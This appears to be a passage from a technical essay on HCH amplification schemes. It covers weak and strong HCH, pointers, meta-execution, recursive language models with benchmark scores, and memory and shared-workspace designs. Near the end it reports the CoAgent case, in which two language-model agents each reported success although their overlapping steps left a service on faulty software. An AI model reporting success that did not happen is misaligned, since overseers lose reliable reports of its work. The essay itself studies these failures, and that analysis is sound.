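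Without the budget, the chain has no last copy. The equation then requires only that

$$M(\text{“}100+100\text{”}) = M(\text{“}2\times100\text{”}).$$

A machine that answers 200 to both questions satisfies this, as does one that answers 150 to both, or 7.

Hugh would never get 100 + 100 wrong, but he could easily end up in a loop on a question he can't check. Suppose someone asks him whether the machine's medical advice is reliable. He isn't a doctor, so he asks the machine the same question and repeats its answer. Both "yes" and "no" are then consistent answers.

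In the comments on *Humans consulting HCH*, cousin_it suggested that HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Or each copy of the human might believe that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof, because the copy he consulted believes it. Christiano agreed that if the questions aren't well-founded, specifying the human isn't enough to specify HCH. He added that anyone who finds a bad solution has to do some work to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one by itself.

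In his exchange with Shah, Hubinger warned that whatever selects among the solutions could have a lot of power over the final result. In training, the selection might depend on little more than where M happens to start. If M begins by answering 150 to both of Shah's questions, it already predicts perfectly what Hugh will say after consulting it. Its loss on those questions is zero, so further training on them would not push it to change its answers. Measuring only how well M predicts Hugh would not reveal the problem.

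### Ruling out the bad solutions

The surest remedy is to make the splitting well-founded. Suppose we can rank questions by whole numbers so that Hugh only asks questions of lower rank than the one he is answering. If two different machines both satisfied the equation, there would be a lowest-ranked question on which they disagreed. Its subquestions all have lower ranks, so both machines would give Hugh the same replies to them, and he would return the same answer. This contradicts the disagreement, so there can be only one solution.

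Hubinger's EXP strategy has this property, because a question about step i leads only to questions about step i − 1. Well-founded splitting also rules out a universal answer that exists only because each copy got it from the next. The copies at the bottom consult nobody, so one of them would have to come up with the answer himself.

Shah doubts that people can do this for the questions they care about. A decision about laser eye surgery, for example, may not have an obvious smaller case the way a sum does. Hubinger replied that a human could in theory ensure well-founded splitting for any claim that a computer can settle. Shah agreed, but compared this to saying that a human could in theory provide a perfect reward, which doesn't help a human who can't. I think Shah is right, because the general recipe is to simulate a Turing machine with numbered steps, and anyone who could write down the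 machine for a decision about surgery would already have solved most of the problem.

Another remedy is to define weak HCH as the limit of the finite trees HCH₀, HCH₁, HCH₂ and so on. Rafael Harth notes in the comments on *Humans consulting HCH* that his level-by-level training of HCH^P would need infinitely many rounds to reach such a limit. The limit exists for well-founded questions, because adding levels changes nothing once the tree is deep enough for every branch to finish.

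The limit does badly on circular questions, which are where we would need it to help. In Shah's chain, suppose the unaided Hugh answers 150 to both questions. Every finite tree then returns 150, so the limit exists but is wrong. Shah remarks that the answer stays the same however large the budget. If the unaided Hugh instead gets 2 × 100 right but still answers 150 to 100 + 100, the answer alternates between 150 and 200 as levels are added, so there is no limit. Letting each level consult a random choice of the two levels before it would damp the alternation, and the machine would settle into answering 150 half the time.

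Christiano used Brouwer's theorem to show that the equation has a solution, but the theorem doesn't identify a good one. Reflective oracles are a standard device for programs that query an oracle about other programs with access to the same oracle. According to *bounded oracle induction*, they rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which includes Brouwer's as a special case. Such a theorem is useful if Hugh always answers the opposite of what the machine predicts, because it allows the machine to answer at random. But Shah's example already has too many solutions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer 200.

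Hugh can also try to detect loops as they happen. A commenter called Vaniver suggests that he send along the whole chain of questions that led to the current one, so that a copy who finds his own question in the chain can report a loop. In weak HCH, the chain has to fit in the message, and a message of polynomial length has room for only polynomially many earlier questions. A tree that always carries the full chain can therefore have only polynomial depth, which reduces its power from EXP back to PSPACE.

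A countdown takes much less text, since a 31-digit number can count down through 10³⁰ levels. Vaniver also mentions passing along numbers that show how finely the problem has been divided. If every copy passes on a smaller number than he received, and whoever receives zero asks nothing, the tree must end and the equation has exactly one solution. The EXP strategy still works, since its step number is already a countdown.

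But Shah's chain also has a countdown, its budget, and it still returns 150. The countdown guarantees one solution, but that solution can be wrong because the last copy may guess instead of reporting that he is stuck, which is what Vaniver recommends.

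## Strong HCH: messages that contain pointers

In weak HCH, everything a copy of Hugh works on has to fit into the question he receives. Strong HCH removes this limit by letting messages contain pointers, either to data or to a copy Hugh has already consulted and can question again. Ought treats these as separate mechanisms and traces pointers to copies back to Christiano's post *Strong HCH* (2016). People often use "strong HCH" to mean both together. Some summaries also include a memory that every copy can write to, but this is a different change with different risks.

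### Pointers to data

Ought writes a pointer by putting square brackets around part of a message. If Hugh asks "What is [300] × [5019]?", the copy who receives the question sees something like "What is #1 × #2?" The copy can use #1 in a subquestion without knowing that it stands for 300, or he can open it. Brackets can be nested, so a pointer may open to a few words and more pointers. A book, for instance, can be a chain in which each pointer opens to a few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

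This is enough to sort Ought's list of a million items. Suppose a pointer to any stretch of the list opens to two more pointers, one for each half, until a stretch contains a single number. When someone asks Hugh to sort #1, he opens it and finds the halves #2 and #3. He asks one copy to sort #2 and another to sort #3, and gets back pointers to two sorted lists, #4 and #5. He then asks a third copy to merge these lists, and returns the result without seeing any of the numbers.

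Each number in the sorted lists comes with a pointer to the numbers after it. The copy who merges two lists opens each one just far enough to see its first number. If he finds 17 and 23, he asks another copy to merge the rest of the first list with the whole of the second. He then replies "17, followed by #6", where #6 points to that copy's reply. The whole job takes up to about 19 million comparisons, and the last merge alone can involve a chain of nearly a million copies, but no copy looks at more than two numbers.

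What a pointer refers to never changes. To "change" a list, Hugh makes a new one, which can reuse parts of the old one by pointing to them. A new message can point only to things that already exist, so no chain of pointers can lead back to its start. A copy who follows pointers will therefore always reach an end, although it may take many steps.

### Pointers to consulted copies

Ought uses the sign @ for a copy in a particular state. Suppose Hugh is comparing two designs for a city's transit system:

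| What Hugh does | Reply | Pointer he gets |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a copy who has received no messages | none | @1 |
| Asks @1 which design is cheaper | "The tram." | @2 |
| Asks @2 "By how much?" | "About a tenth." | @3 |
| Asks @2 "What could change your mind?" | "Higher land prices." | @4 |

"By how much?" makes sense to @2, who remembers the first question, but not to @1. Hugh has asked @2 two different follow-up questions, and neither affected the other, so the copy at @4 has never heard "By how much?" Hugh can still use all four pointers and can include any of them in a message.

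Ought keeps the old states because this makes a copy's job easy to describe. He should return whatever is most helpful to the person who created him. If a follow-up question altered @2 itself, everyone else holding that pointer would be talking to a different Hugh, although nobody had sent them a message. A copy could then influence distant parts of the tree without going through the person he was working for.

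Fixed states also keep the definition of HCH intact. A copy's state depends only on his history t, meaning what he has read and done so far, so the equation becomes

$$M(t, q) = H(t, q, M).$$

If states could change, asking the same pointer the same question might produce different answers at different times, so no function M could match them all.

Pointers to copies add no computational power to pointers to data, because Hugh could always send a pointer to the written history instead. They are still useful because they let a third person question a copy directly. Hugh can give @2 to another copy and ask whether the cost estimate is sound. That copy can put the same question to @2 in two different wordings, and @2 can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. The scheme of Guan and colleagues, in which a checker resets a model and questions it again, relies on the same ability.

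Follow-up questions also make HCH less like an ordinary day's work by Hugh. In weak HCH, every copy starts fresh and works for a limited time. A copy who receives a thousand follow-up questions may have worked for a thousand days and know far more about the problem than the Hugh who is consulting him. That Hugh may do little except tell him to carry on. Most of the judgment then comes from one very long conversation, and it is less clear that Hugh would endorse the outcome.

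A pointer to something outside the tree, such as the person using the system, can't work the same way, because nobody can return a real user to the moment before they read a message. For these cases Ought suggests a pointer, &1, that nobody can copy. Sending a message through &1 uses it up and returns a new pointer, &2. If Hugh passes &1 to a copy of himself, he loses it, so two copies can't interfere with each other by talking to the user at once.

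### Reaching R

Hubinger proves that strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that some algorithm always answers correctly, using the same strategy as in his first proof for weak HCH. Each copy performs one step of a Turing machine and asks another copy about the new situation. In strong HCH, however, the messages can refer to the tape through pointers, so no copy has to write it out.

Both Hubinger and Ought suggest storing the tape as a doubly linked list, in which every cell points to both of its neighbours. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule that nothing changes after its creation, because two neighbouring cells would have to point at each other and neither could come first. Hubinger keeps separate lists for the two sides of the head, however, and these work just as well if every cell points only away from the head. For the toy machine from the proofs for weak HCH,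 the copies receive these messages:

| State | Under the head | Left of the head | Right of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | #1 (empty) | #2 (empty) |
| B | blank | [0, followed by #1] | #2 |
| C | 0 | #1 | [1, followed by #2] |

The copy who receives the second message looks up the rule for state B and a blank cell, which is to write a 1 and move left. He puts the 1 at the front of the right-hand list. Then he opens the left-hand list, takes out the 0, which is now under the head, and keeps the pointer to the rest. The next copy sees a 0 in state C and answers "accept". Each step takes the same small amount of work whether the tape has two cells or 10³⁰. The only part of a message that grows with the problem is the problem statement, which each copy writes out again.

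Induction on the number of remaining steps then shows, as before, that the answer is right for every machine that halts. The argument that limited weak HCH to EXP no longer applies, because it relied on counting the possible questions, and two questions with identical wording can now point to different data. Plain text can also reach R if messages may grow from one level to the next, but copies deep in the tree must then read enormous texts. With pointers, a copy at any depth reads only a few words besides the problem.

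Ought mentions another way to see that recursion and pointers are enough to carry out any computation. The programming language Scheme is so simple that a well-known textbook gives a Scheme interpreter written in Scheme. Ought expects that copies of Hugh could probably act out a version of this interpreter without much trouble if it leaves out commands that overwrite stored values.

### Why R is the limit

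Strong HCH can't solve problems outside R as long as every chain of subquestions ends. An ordinary computer can simulate the idealized Hugh, keep the data in memory and treat each consultation as a subroutine. Each copy has time for only finitely many subquestions, so if no chain goes on forever, the whole tree is finite. The computer therefore eventually finishes, which is enough because R has no time limit.

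The condition about chains is essential because the equation M(q) = H(q, M) also applies to questions whose chains never end. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether some program ever halts. The copy in charge of step s runs that one step. If the program halts there, he answers "It halts at step s." Otherwise he asks the machine about step s + 1. If the reply names a step later than s, he passes it on; otherwise he answers "never".

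Now take a program that runs forever, and suppose the machine's answer is that the program halts at step 500. Each copy could have got this claim only from the next copy, so the copy in charge of step 500 must give it too. But he can see that the program doesn't halt there, and he passes on only claims about later steps. The machine therefore doesn't satisfy the equation. The same argument rules out every other step number, so "never" is the only consistent answer.

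A machine that satisfies the equation everywhere would solve the halting problem. The step number may be too long to fit in a message, but the copies can pass it on as a pointer and read just enough digits to compare it with their own step. No computer could be such a machine, because no algorithm solves the halting problem, and anyone who ran the tree for a program that never halts would wait forever. R is therefore the right limit for strong HCH as a process that finishes, but the equation alone also allows machines that exceed it.

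### Pointers that nobody can tamper with

In Hubinger's proof, a copy opens at most one cell of the tape, even at the millionth step, and trusts that the rest are correct. If those other cells could change after being written, every copy could follow the rules and the tree would still return the result of a different computation. No copy could detect the error, because each would see a situation that the rules allow.

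A pointer must also lead to the data itself, not to M's account of it. In a trained system, an ordinary program therefore has to store and retrieve the data. If M supplied it instead, any mistake M made would amount to a change in the tape. Engineers can already detect changes by using a fingerprint computed from the content as its address. This only protects against later alterations, though, and doesn't catch an entry that was false when it was written.

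### Meta-execution

With pointers, Hugh still reads his question in the normal way and decides what to do next by thinking about it. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's proposals, breaks up this step as well. Christiano describes meta-execution as a combination of annotated functional programming, strong HCH and one level of indirection.

The messages come from annotated functional programming. They consist of nested parts that never change, with a plain-language description of how the parts fit together. In strong HCH, copies of Hugh can pass these messages to each other. With indirection, the system asks a tree of Hughs what a good action would be in the situation that the pointer #1 refers to, instead of showing Hugh the situation and asking for his next action.

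Ought's example shows how little each copy needs to see. Suppose pointer #1 leads to a question whose first word is "Read". Opening #1 reveals only that there is a question, which starts with word #2 and continues with words #3. Opening #2 reveals a word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5. A copy must also open #4 to see the letter R.

The main gain is that nobody has to read a whole message. If reading some text in full would make Hugh malfunction, a tree of Hughs may be able to analyse it piece by piece without anyone seeing all of it. The system can also reuse more of its work, because any action Hugh takes before opening a pointer is the same whatever is behind it. For example, a copy who merges two sorted lists always starts by opening both, so the system can ask him for this first move once and store the answer. And if the situation behind #1 includes notes on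 what an agent has done so far, the action that comes back can include updated notes, so the tree can simulate someone who remembers earlier steps.

This indirection greatly increases the work. If it takes a tree of 1,000 Hughs to choose one action, a task that needs a million actions requires a billion Hughs, and a second level of indirection would multiply the work again. Hugh also loses most of his tacit knowledge. He can tell at a glance that a sentence is sarcastic or that a proof looks suspicious, but a copy who sees one word at a time needs explicit rules, which somebody must write.

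Ought raises a related worry about asking copies to inspect a large computation. If the system could reason well in small pieces, it could use this ability to improve how it splits up problems, but it may not be able to reason this way until it already splits them well. The same difficulty seems to apply to meta-execution, where the copies have to understand a question before they can decide how someone should handle it.

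### Unread contents and people who can't be resumed

In weak HCH, Hugh could have read every word he passes on, but in strong HCH he may return #7 as his final answer even though nobody has read all of it. The first person to read it all may be whoever asked the question.

Labels make this worse, because copies act on a pointer's description without checking it. Suppose #4 is described as a sorted list but has one number out of place. The copies who merge it with #5 all do their jobs correctly, and the result is still wrong. Comparing each number with the next would catch the error, and for a list of that length this takes about half a million comparisons, far fewer than sorting it. But someone has to think to ask for the check. A long plan is harder to check, because the flaw may be in how page 3 fits with page 300, and a copy who opens only one of these pages will find nothing wrong.

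Pointers to copies have a more practical problem. Nobody can save a person's state and resume it later, so there is no @2 in a tree of real people. Ought instead gives each follow-up question to a new worker, along with the record of what the earlier one read and wrote. Anything the earlier worker didn't write down is lost, as it is when Ought brings in a new person after each reply.

The loss matters most when Hugh asks for reasons. If he asks "Why did you think the tram was cheaper?", the new worker has to find a reason in the notes, and it may not be the one that persuaded the first worker. Hugh can learn whether the notes support the conclusion, but not how the first worker reached it.

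Language models fit the idea of a resumable copy much better than people do. A program can restore a model's exact state any number of times by giving the model the same text again. With a model in Hugh's place, @2 is just a saved transcript.

### Recursive language models

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers often get worse well before it reaches this limit. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) get around this problem with something very close to a data pointer. They store the user's entire prompt as a variable in a Python session. The top-level model, called the root, initially sees only basic information about the prompt, such as its length, a short extract from the beginning and how to access the rest.

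The root then writes code that searches the text, prints parts of it or cuts it into pieces. The code can call a language model on each piece and store the replies in new variables. If the code prints something long, the root receives only a short part of it. The process ends when the code puts an answer into a variable called Final.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the calls come from inside the code. A model that has to write out each request can delegate only a few tasks, but a short loop can make a separate call for every line of a document, or even every pair of lines.

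They tested this with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls, and with Qwen3-Coder, an open model, in both roles. At depth 0, the root has the Python session but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at depths 2 and 3 the models that it calls can have sessions of their own. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions about 1,000 documents, between 6 and 11 million tokens (words or parts of words) in total. OOLONG has shorter texts in which almost every line matters, and in OOLONG-Pairs almost every pair of entries matters. The scores, out of 100, were:

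| Root and task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

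The models alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit into their input. GPT-5 scored 88 once it could access them through code, even without calling other models. Calls helped on tasks where every line or pair matters. With more depth, GPT-5 kept improving on OOLONG-Pairs, but Qwen3-Coder did worse on OOLONG at depth 2 than it did with no help. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in its code, which it also makes in the lower sessions. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions and their OOLONG set only 50, so small differences between depths are weak evidence.

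A further test suggests that giving a model the ability to split up a problem doesn't teach it how to do so. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model at depth 1, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints about splitting. On the mathematics problems, it scored 26.0% alone, 5.6% as a recursive model without the hints, and 32.0% with them.

Later papers raise doubts about the recursion. In an early version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues kept to depth 1 and suggested that others try deeper calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduces that version with two open models, reports that deeper calls led to redundant work, badly formatted output and very long running times. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compares recursive models with a version that handles the text through code but makes no recursive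 calls. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, the version without calls could be more accurate and faster. Even where recursion helped, most of the improvement over the plain model came from the code. For strong HCH, these results are good evidence that pointers to data help, but only weak evidence that deep trees do.

There is also a theoretical reason to want both recursion and data pointers. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study models that can open a fresh context for a subproblem and get back only the answer. These models closely resemble weak HCH and have the same limit. If every context has polynomial length, they can solve exactly the problems in EXP, and a more elaborate program for managing the calls wouldn't change this. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten the text that a call has to read. If the answer is somewhere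 in a very long input, the model needs another way to get at it, which a data pointer provides.

In their experiments, splitting a problem into subproblems helped, at least for a model trained to do it. They trained small models to reproduce the search for a winning move in Go on a 4-by-4 board. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model got 38.5% completely right, compared with 1.0% for a model that wrote the whole search as one text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies the same arrangement, in which the calling model never sees how a subproblem was solved.

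None of these systems is a full strong HCH. They mostly lack pointers to consulted copies. In the prompt that *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses for a recursive model, the functions for single calls return plain text, so a follow-up question has to repeat whatever matters from the earlier exchange. An older design, in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), comes closer because a model can call a named subtask again, and the subtask continues from its earlier history. But each call adds to that history, so the name doesn't work like Ought's @1, which always refers to the same state.

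Code also does much of the work that copies of Hugh would do. One line of Python sorts a million numbers without a chain of merging copies. The variables can be overwritten, and nobody has trained the models to answer as a particular person would. But the problem of unread contents carries over fully. The root can return a variable it has never read in full, which is how recursive models produce answers longer than they could write in one go. Zhang and colleagues list safeguards for such systems among the questions that researchers have hardly begun to explore.

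## Versions with memory: notes, edits and shared workspaces

In strong HCH, a copy of Hugh can open any pointer he receives, but nobody can change what it refers to. Other designs allow such changes, or keep information from one consultation for the next. "HCH with memory" has no standard definition. Ought's taxonomy comes closest. It describes several such designs, but not as versions of one scheme. They differ mainly in how much they store, from a page of notes to every past answer, every workspace in the tree, or a memory that all copies can read and change.

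### Notes for the next person

The simplest design has no tree at all. Hugh works on a problem for 15 minutes and leaves notes, and a new copy carries on from there. For three people, Ought writes this as

$$f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, \text{“init”}))).$$

The innermost H goes first and receives the problem x, the number of people still to come, and a blank page marked "init". His notes go to the next person, who also sees x and knows that one more person will follow. Whatever the last person writes is the answer.

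Suppose x asks for the total of 90 receipts, and each person has time to add up only 30. The first person writes "Receipts 1 to 30 come to 412." The second adds the next 30 and writes "Receipts 1 to 60 come to 951." If the first had written only "412", the second would not have known where to start.

Ought suggests dividing the workspace into labelled slots, so that new results can overwrite old ones and the notes don't keep growing. This keeps the page short enough to read, but a new person sees only the latest version of each slot, without the memory of earlier versions and why they changed that someone who had worked on the problem from the beginning would have. Ought suggests giving up the idea that the workers together act as one person with a continuous memory, and instead giving each of them 15 minutes to make a single change.

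### A relay of programmers

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber led a trial of such chains with input from Ought's team. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematics and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with the problem, the code so far and a shared document for notes. Players had seen none of the previous work before their turn.

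One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, so many problems received about as much time as one person would have needed. But the time was unevenly spread, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work. They made no rigorous comparison, and players might do better with practice.

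The individual failures are more informative than the success rate. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it. One line of their code stayed wrong until the end, because it was hard for any player to understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find the mistake. On another problem, the players' final answer was off by only 0.00000001.

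One player recalls in the comments that he sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it could take his whole turn. He made the most progress when the notes described a small job he could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to label their notes so others could tell what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

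Unlike in HCH, the players in the trial were different people, and each saw the whole problem. Still, the trial shows how much depends on the notes. In a tree, a subquestion defines a copy's task and leaves out everything else, but in a chain somebody has to use part of a turn to write instructions that do the same.

### What a chain can compute

If Hugh is again an idealized polynomial-time human, a chain with a polynomial number of people, like a tree of fixed depth, can solve only problems in P. Without a limit on the number of people, the problems a chain can solve depend on the size of its memory.

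If the notes have room for s symbols, plus a little extra for the machine's state and head position, the copies can use them as the tape of a Turing machine. Each copy carries out one step, as in Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, but overwrites a single cell instead of writing out the whole tape again. The chain of copies can therefore solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve with s cells.

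It can't do much more than that. A computer can simulate the chain by storing the notes and the current person's workspace, which it erases before the next person starts. This takes s cells plus a polynomial number for the workspace. Matching the two directions gives:

| Size of the rewritable memory | Problems that the chain can solve |
|---|---|
| Polynomial | PSPACE |
| Exponential | EXPSPACE |
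| Unlimited | R, if the chain always stops |

EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. One example is deciding whether two search patterns match exactly the same texts, if a pattern can contain instructions such as "repeat this part 1,000 times". This complexity class comes between NEXP and R. A copy doesn't have time to read all of an exponentially large memory, but he can go straight to the cell he needs by its number.

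A limited memory also limits the number of useful steps, for the same reason that capped messages limit useful depth in weak HCH. A memory of s bits has only 2ˢ possible states, so a chain of more than 2ˢ steps must repeat itself.

The first two rows follow almost directly from the definitions of these classes. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, use the standard definition of SPACE[s(n)] as the class of problems that a one-tape Turing machine can solve with at most a constant multiple of s(n) cells on inputs of length n. PSPACE is the union of SPACE[s(n)] over all polynomials s(n), and EXPSPACE is the union over exponentials.

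Li and Wang prove a matching result for an idealized language model of fixed size. The model can write any number of symbols, but each new one depends only on a window of the last s(n) symbols. If s(n) is at least n, such a model can solve exactly the problems in SPACE[s(n)], so a polynomial window gives PSPACE. In the proof, the model simulates a Turing machine much as people might keep recopying their notes. Each new symbol pushes the oldest one out of the window, so the model has to keep copying the tape forward, changing a cell where the machine would. Simulating a machine that takes t steps on s cells may therefore take the model about t × s steps.

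*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) demonstrates the unlimited-memory case with a real model. A deterministic language model with a limited input length is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external store of named entries. A short program fetches the next prompt from the store, inserts any values the prompt refers to, sends it to the model, and saves the values its reply assigns to names. The reply also determines which prompt comes next.

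Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this system imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. The one he chose has 15 states and two symbols. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the model receives only 29 different prompts, however long the tape is. He ran all 29 with randomness turned off, and the model gave the right reply every time. By induction, the simulation is correct for any number of steps. He still describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Other models failed, and he couldn't get this one to handle "if ... then ... else" reliably, so he used only "if ... then".

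The model only has to look up 29 rules, which an attentive clerk could also do. Nearly all of the computational power comes from the memory. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), shows that a model doesn't need the external memory if it can keep writing indefinitely.

A chain with polynomial notes is no stronger than weak HCH in which each copy asks at most one subquestion, since both give PSPACE. A chain with exponential memory can solve everything that weak HCH with capped messages can, since EXPSPACE contains EXP. But strong HCH already reaches R using pointers to immutable data, so overwriting data doesn't let it solve any new problems.

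Making a new version instead of overwriting the old one needn't take much extra work. Suppose a million entries are stored in a structure of pointers that splits in two at every fork. To change one entry, a copy of the human makes about 20 new pointers, one for each fork on the way to it, and reuses the rest. So in a tree of copies, the case for memory has to be that it saves work or is more convenient.

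### Saving past answers

A cache stores each answer with the input Hugh saw when he gave it. Before calling another copy of Hugh, the system checks the cache for an answer to the same input.

The Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on show how much this can save. Each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. When someone asks Hugh for F(30), he asks one copy for F(29) and another for F(28), and adds their replies. The copies do the same until they reach F(1) or F(0), which they know. If C(n) is the number of people it takes to find F(n), then C(0) = C(1) = 1, and for larger n

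$$C(n) = 1 + C(n-1) + C(n-2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C(30) = 2F(31) - 1 = 2{,}692{,}537.$$

But the tree contains only 31 different questions, from F(0) to F(30). With a cache, 31 people each answer one question, and the system looks up the other 28 replies they need. At 15 minutes per person, this reduces the total work from about 77 years of nonstop work for one person to less than eight hours.

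The cache doesn't change the answer. In plain HCH, a reply depends only on the question, so a copy receives the same reply whether it comes from the cache or from a new tree. By induction from the bottom of the tree up, every copy gives the same answer as it would without the cache. The computer in the argument for why weak HCH stops at EXP used a table in the same way.

This holds only if the cache records everything that affects the answer. In Rohin Shah's example of a circular chain, a copy whose budget has run out guesses that 100 + 100 is 150. If the cache stores this under the question alone, a later copy with plenty of budget will also receive 150. If that later copy had asked first, the cache might have stored 200 for everyone. The system can avoid this by storing the budget along with the question.

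Caches also interfere with voting. Reliability amplification uses three separate attempts at a question because one of them may go wrong by chance. If the system answers all three from the cache, the vote is always unanimous, and a failure rate of 0.1% stays at 0.1%. Each attempt needs its own label so that the cache treats it as a new question.

### Workspaces that stay open

In an ordinary tree, Hugh's workspace closes when he replies, so nobody can correct a mistake in it later. Ought finds this demanding, because one careless reply can spoil the work of everyone who relies on it. In Ought's design with persistent workspaces, each workspace starts with an empty answer and stays open. The system keeps showing workspaces to new copies of Hugh, who can each make a small improvement or pass.

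If someone changes an answer, the system copies the new answer into the workspace that asked for it and marks that workspace as stale, which means that another Hugh has to look at it. If someone rewords a subquestion, the workspace that deals with it also becomes stale. Here is how the system might fix a slip in the calculation of 351 × 5019:

| What happens | 300 × 5019 | 51 × 5019 | 351 × 5019 |
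|---|---|---|---|
| Both subquestions have answers | 1,505,700 | 255,869 | empty, stale |
| A Hugh adds them | 1,505,700 | 255,869 | 1,761,569 |
| Another Hugh corrects a digit | 1,505,700 | 255,969 | 1,761,569, stale |
| Another Hugh adds again | 1,505,700 | 255,969 | 1,761,669 |

Nobody has to redo 300 × 5019. A spreadsheet similarly recalculates only the cells that depend on a change. The system can also treat new information from outside as an edit, so if a user adds a fact halfway through, only the workspaces that depend on it become stale.

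Someone or something other than Hugh has to choose which workspace comes next, because he sees only one at a time. Ought suggests that cycling through all the workspaces may eventually produce good answers, although the choice of workspace could greatly affect how long this takes. Budgets are also harder to handle. Ought's best guess is to give a new workspace a small budget and increase it later, which would also mark the workspace as stale.

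Suppose no question leads back to itself, and Hugh's answer depends only on the question and the current replies. The answers then settle from the bottom of the tree upward. As long as the system doesn't neglect any workspace, the result is the same as in ordinary HCH, whatever order it uses.

In this design, Hugh sees an existing answer and decides whether he can improve it, rather than starting afresh. If the first draft recommends a tram and seems sensible, he may leave it unchanged, but he might have done the same if it had recommended buses. The tree's final answer can therefore depend on which draft came first. This may be harmless, but it means the process no longer defines a single answer.

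### One store for everyone

A shared store goes further by letting any copy change something that any other copy is using. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early language-model systems gave each agent its own memory and had agents send each other messages. This prevented direct interference, but agents often repeated each other's work and had only fragments of the context. Shared stores reduced the duplication but created new problems, such as clutter, conflicting changes and a lack of control over who could read or change what.

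*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes an extreme case in which agents have no private memory and communicate only by writing on a common blackboard. One agent looks for contradictions on the board and another cleans it up.

Ought's objection to altering a consulted copy also applies to the board. When Hugh changes the board, he affects the copy he is working for and other copies he doesn't know about, working on questions he hasn't seen. An edit that helps the copy above him may mislead the others. He can't weigh these effects because he doesn't know about them, so he can no longer decide what to write just by trying to be helpful. An aim that someone writes on the board could also outlast the consultation it came from.

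The answers also start to depend on the order in which the copies work. Suppose the board lists the cost of a tram line as 100 million. One copy has to add 10% for overruns, and another has to add 50 million for land. The total is 160 million if the first copy edits the figure before the second, and 165 million if the second goes first.

| What happens | Cost on the board at the end |
|---|---|
| Overruns first, then land | 160 million |
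| Land first, then overruns | 165 million |
| Both copies read 100, and the one with overruns writes last | 110 million |
| Both copies read 100, and the one with land writes last | 150 million |

Every copy has followed his instructions, but there are four possible results. The first two are at least consistent, although someone should have decided whether the 10% applies to the land. In the last two, one copy's work is lost. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that share data, defines this accident as two agents reading the same version of an item and both writing changes based on it, the second without rereading the item after the first change.

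A shared board therefore breaks the definition of HCH, just as changeable copies would. The machine's reply now depends on the board's contents s as well as on the question, and the consultation may leave different contents s′ behind:

$$(\text{answer}, s') = M(q, s).$$

To define the tree's output, we now have to specify what is on the board at the start and the order in which the copies use it.

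Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a real mix-up of this kind in *CoAgent*. Two language-model agents worked at the same time on a cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. Several services were running a faulty version of their software, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service was running.

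A listed the services before B made the trial copy, so the copy wasn't on A's list. B looked up the service's version before A had repaired it, so the copy got the faulty version. Both agents reported success. The fault arose because their steps overlapped. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had finished first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too. Dividing the items between the agents would not have helped, because they never changed the same item.

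### Controlling the order and tracking changes

Ought's taxonomy suggests two replies to its own objection. One is to use a pointer that nobody can duplicate, which Ought introduced for contact with the outside world. If the board can be reached only through such a pointer, only one copy can use it at a time. In the tram example, the top Hugh hands the pointer to the copy who deals with overruns, gets a new pointer back, and hands that one to the copy who deals with land. The result is 160 million, and the top Hugh, who knew about both jobs, chose their order. However, nobody else can use the board while one copy holds the pointer.

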